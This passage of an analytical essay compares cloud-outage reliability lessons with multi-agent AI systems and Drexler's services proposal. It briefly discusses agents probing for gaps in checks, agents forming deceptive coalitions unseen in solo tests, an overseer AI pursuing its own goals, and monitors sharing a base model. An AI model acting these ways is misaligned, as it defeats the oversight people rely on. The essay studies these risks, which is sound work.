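Other researchers responded to Perrow's claim by studying organisations that do dangerous work with very few accidents, such as air traffic control and aircraft carriers in peacetime. A passage quoted in the first chapter of *Organizing for Reliability* describes this work as a "counterpoint" that Perrow's claim encouraged. The researchers credited these *high-reliability organisations* with technical expertise, constant attention to possible failures and a willingness to let people on the spot make decisions.

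Leveson, Dulac and colleagues (2009) criticize both sides in *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*. Perrow ranked nuclear weapons among the riskiest systems, yet none had detonated by accident, while mining, which he ranked much lower, has a long record of deaths. He classified whole industries, but engineers choose how tightly to couple each design. They argue that air traffic control is safe because its designers made it loosely coupled, dividing the sky into sectors, limiting what passes between them, and keeping aircraft far enough apart for controllers to correct a mistake in time.

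Air traffic control is probably the best example of dividing a system to confine errors, but it depends on the empty space between aircraft as well as on the sectors. That space limits how many aircraft can fly, much as spare capacity adds to a cloud operator's costs. The high-reliability organisations also understood their technology almost completely and changed it slowly, whereas AI developers replace their models often and cannot fully explain why a model fails.

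Leveson and colleagues also explain when a component can safely act on its own. Even the lowest-ranking sailor on an aircraft carrier may abort a landing, which is almost always safe because there is little other traffic. But a pilot who aborts a landing at a busy airport may fly towards an aircraft that is taking off. Similarly, a service can usually refuse excess requests safely, but a program that moves traffic to another region can do so safely only if that region has room.

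### What AI services have in common with cloud services

AI services run on clouds, so they share the clouds' networks, databases and control planes. They also share a dependency that ordinary software lacks, the base model. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, expect a small number of similar models to power many agents, because few companies can afford to train the best ones. Agents that use the same model can fail in the same way without exchanging a message.

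*Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (2026) models this danger mathematically for finance, where one fault in a shared AI model can hit many institutions at once. In its analysis, dividing the agents into segments and varying their design affect how a fault spreads between them, but the risk of a shock that hits them all falls only if someone prevents the fault or removes the shared exposure. Amazon's cells likewise don't contain a faulty update that reaches all of them.

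AI services also resemble cloud services in their use of automatic retries. AI operators have the same reason as Uber to keep little spare capacity, because idle processors cost money whether they are meant for running models or serving web pages.

The lessons about load therefore carry over best. A server that can complete 1,000 requests a second and receives 1,400 is overloaded whether the requests are for kettle prices or legal advice. Lu and colleagues' experiment supports this, because a feedback loop much like the one caused by an empty cache kept their model server degraded after a surge.

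Most AI agents in business are still less connected than cloud services. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, a report for the Australian government that draws on interviews with companies in mid-2026, reports no case yet of a company deliberately connecting different agents across business functions. Customer-facing systems often had only one agent active at a time, and any handover passed the whole request to the next agent. In Perrow's terms, such systems are fairly linear. They could become much more complex if companies let their agents negotiate with other companies' agents.

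### Errors that nobody notices

When a payment service fails, its callers get errors and its customers complain. A model that invents a delivery date still returns it on time and in the right format, so timeouts, health checks and circuit breakers do not detect the error. Cloud services occasionally return wrong results in this way too, as when Cloudflare's older proxy gave every visitor a bot score of zero, but in most of the published outages, services stopped working.

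Hammond and colleagues had GPT-3.5 rewrite 100 news articles repeatedly in different styles, then answer factual questions about each version. The share of correct answers fell from about 96% at the start to under 60% by the eighth rewrite, an average loss of about 6% per step. The model was old and some of the rewrites were meant to be humorous, so a current model would probably lose less. The pattern still matters because such errors can build up without any single rewrite looking like a failure.

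Stricter interfaces can catch some errors. In an example from *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, a contractor asks a chatbot for a flight to Sydney, and the chatbot passes a written summary to a booking agent. The summary omits the departure airport, so the booking agent assumes the traveller is an executive from head office and books business class from the wrong city. If the chatbot has to complete a form instead, the blank field makes the booking agent stop and ask. But a form only reveals missing information, so the booking would still go through if the chatbot entered the wrong airport.

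Wrong information can also persist after its cause is fixed. Suppose an AI service in the kettle shop wrongly records that one model of kettle is unsafe. Other agents read the record, warn customers and write summaries of the warnings. Engineers correct the service, but by then the claim is in dozens of documents that agents keep reading and repeating. This resembles a metastable failure, with the stored documents in place of the queue. It may be harder to end, because a restart can empty a queue but would leave the documents unchanged. The Australian report recommends labelling agent-generated content and regularly checking important facts against an outside source.

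### Components that adapt

An ordinary payment service follows fixed rules, whereas an AI component can respond to circumstances its developers did not plan for. This could make failures milder. For example, an agent that receives an "overloaded" message might postpone unimportant work or use another source, even if no engineer had written a rule for that case.

Adaptation also makes testing less informative. Hammond and colleagues cite Q-learning, in which a program learns from rewards. A program learning alone will find the best strategy under fairly modest conditions, but when several learn at once, each changes the problem the others are trying to solve, and they may cycle through strategies without settling. In theoretical studies, chaotic behaviour becomes more common as the number of learners grows, although Hammond and colleagues knew of no case of this in the most advanced AI systems.

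A test of an adaptive component shows only how it behaved with the components it was interacting with at the time. Cloud engineers have a milder version of this problem, because other teams can change their retry settings, but the retry code doesn't rewrite itself in response to the server.

### Components with aims of their own

Drexler's proposal mainly addresses the danger of a powerful AI system pursuing goals its developers did not intend. Cloud outages provide almost no evidence about this danger, because a client in a retry storm does not look for a way around the limit when a server refuses its requests.

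If one request in a million can slip past a check, the gap may never matter when requests have no intention behind them, but an agent that searches for the gap might use it every time. Measures with enough safety margin to handle overload could therefore fail against such an agent, and their record in the cloud would not reveal this weakness. Cloud outages are also not evidence for or against Drexler's argument that a bounded task gives a system no reason to develop wider aims.

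The stock market is a somewhat closer comparison. On 6 May 2010, US shares lost about $1 trillion in value in 15 minutes, while trading programs, each with a narrow job and a simple aim, reacted to one another. A temporary halt to trading interrupted this feedback. Hammond and colleagues report that later studies found the programs contributed to the crash by exploiting temporary imbalances, but did not blame them for starting it. The programs' aims were ordinary and known to their owners, so the crash is evidence about feedback between competing agents rather than about hidden goals.

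### Ngo's doubts about services

In *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services*, Ngo (2019) argues that Drexler's proposal faces a dilemma, because powerful services are hard to make safe individually, while weaker ones are hard to combine into something that can compete with a unified agent. Ngo doubts that complex tasks divide neatly. Writing the comments, for example, required keeping a general impression of Drexler's ideas in mind and revising it throughout, and Ngo does not see how separate services could share that work.

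Something also has to choose and combine the services. Ngo expects this to require an overseer with broad knowledge and long-term plans, which might use the other services to pursue its own goals. Companies will also want to remove people who slow the system down. If a chief executive cannot improve on an AI system's strategy, the company may let the system run the business and tell it to maximise shareholder value. Ngo says Drexler agrees that this would be dangerous.

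Drexler's best reply would be that the overseer could itself consist of bounded services. Ngo anticipates this and says the disagreement would then be about whether such an overseer could compete. Kim and colleagues' comparison suggests that the answer depends on the task, since teams of agents did much better than a single agent on financial research and much worse on planning in a game. A commenter on *Updating Drexler's CAIS model* sides with Ngo, arguing that AI has been moving towards one large unified system. That is a fair description of the models, but one large model can still fill many limited roles.

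Cloud outages suggest a further problem with an overseer, even one with harmless aims. It would act as a control plane, so every service that waited for its instructions would stop when it failed. Engineers might also need the overseer to fix the failure, as OpenAI's engineers needed their overloaded control plane in 2024.

### Safe agents in unsafe systems

Researchers call an agent *aligned* if it acts according to the wishes of the people it works for. Hammond and colleagues argue that even capable, aligned agents with very similar objectives can produce disastrous results together. *Agentic Microphysics* (2026) makes the same argument and adds that agents may form deceptive coalitions in a network even if they avoid them when tested alone. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) mentions congestion that overwhelms shared resources and cascades that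 amplify an initial move, both of which also occur in cloud services.

One objection is that the harmful groups may have contained flawed agents. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) argues that aligned agents can form misaligned groups, but acknowledges that none of the studies it cites establishes that the agents were perfectly aligned beforehand. The objection is a good one against the theoretical claim, but it is less reassuring in practice, because developers cannot establish perfect alignment either and have to decide whether agents that passed their individual tests are safe together. In one of the cited studies, with identical models and prompts, changing the order in which agents interacted substantially altered the group's decisions, an effect that tests of each agent alone would not reveal.

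The interaction may also matter mainly because it makes other problems worse. One participant in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts, calls multi-agent systems more a catalyst of other risks than a risk of their own. Microsoft's outage fits this description, since an ordinary lock defect became a worldwide failure when the system redirected traffic.

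Hammond and colleagues also raise two possibilities that bear directly on Drexler's proposal. Narrow systems that plan research, predict the properties of molecules and synthesise chemicals might together be able to design dangerous compounds, although none could do so alone. A group of services might even act as if it had a goal that no member has. Hammond and colleagues call such discussions speculative and, early in 2025, knew of no example of collective agency among advanced AI agents that posed an obvious risk. Drexler already expects services to have wide abilities in combination, so the second possibility would be a much more serious objection than the first if anyone observed it.

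In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) develop Drexler's picture into a safety plan. They argue that general intelligence may first appear in a network of limited agents that delegate tasks to one another, perhaps without anyone recognising it at once. They want agents to trade services in markets separated from the open internet and critical infrastructure, with people checking any output that would affect the outside world. Monitoring, regulation and safeguards on each agent would add layers of defence.

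Proponents of layered safeguards say the layers would be robust together if their failures were largely uncorrelated. That condition is hard to meet if the agents and their monitors use the same base model. Human review also has limited capacity. If people can review 100 outputs an hour and agents produce 1,000, the queue grows by 900 an hour, and the operator has to slow the agents, hire more reviewers or let some outputs through unchecked.

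### One large program or one general agent

In ordinary software, the alternative to many services is one large program. Suppose the kettle shop has six parts, each of which independently fails 0.1% of the time. Browsing requires three of them and buying requires all six. If the shop is one program, a failure in any part crashes all of it. If the parts are separate services, one can fail without crashing the others, but the connections between them can fail too.

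| Design | Browsing works | Buying works |
|---|---|---|
| One program | 99.4% | 99.4% |
| Six services with perfect connections | 99.7% | 99.4% |
| Six services, each connection failing 0.1% of the time | 99.5% | 98.9% |

With imperfect connections, dividing the program makes browsing slightly more reliable and buying less reliable. Retries would fix many of the connection failures but could cause a retry storm. These figures are invented, and a real comparison would be difficult because companies rarely build the same product both ways and run both under the same load.

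One large program would still be vulnerable to metastable failure. The small Java program that Huang and colleagues tested got stuck because of its own garbage collection, with no other service involved. Google's ten-server cascade involves identical copies of a single service, and a large program also needs several copies to serve many customers. Combining the six parts would remove the retries between them but leave these other feedback loops in place.

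The alternative to building AI from bounded services is a single general agent. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* contrasts the isolated error of a single agent with the chain of errors that can spread silently through a group. A single agent also avoids handovers and can see the whole problem, which helped models correct mistakes in Bu and colleagues' experiment. But errors can still build up within one agent. The same report says that on long plans, where nothing reveals whether a step was right, early errors compound over every later step.

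A single agent may also have more power to act on a mistake. If one agent runs the kettle shop and wrongly concludes that every kettle is defective, it can withdraw the products, refund customers and cancel orders with suppliers. An agent that may only edit the catalogue could only withdraw the products. The shop could also limit the general agent by requiring separate approval for refunds and cancellations. Permissions and independent checks limit the damage in both designs, but a divided system has more obvious places to put them.

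A general agent would probably contain its errors less well than a well-divided system with strict permissions, but better than a chain of agents that accept their inputs without checking them. In practice, it would also not run alone, since developers can run millions of copies of a model once they have paid to train it, as Hammond and colleagues point out. A flaw in a popular general agent would appear in every copy, and the copies would compete for the same machines.

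The comparison is different for an agent that works against people. Despite the other criticisms, Ngo thinks a superintelligence made of services would be significantly less likely to cause an existential catastrophe, such as human extinction, than a unified agent with unbounded goals. Reliability has little bearing on that judgement, because a hostile agent that made no mistakes would be more dangerous than one that made many.
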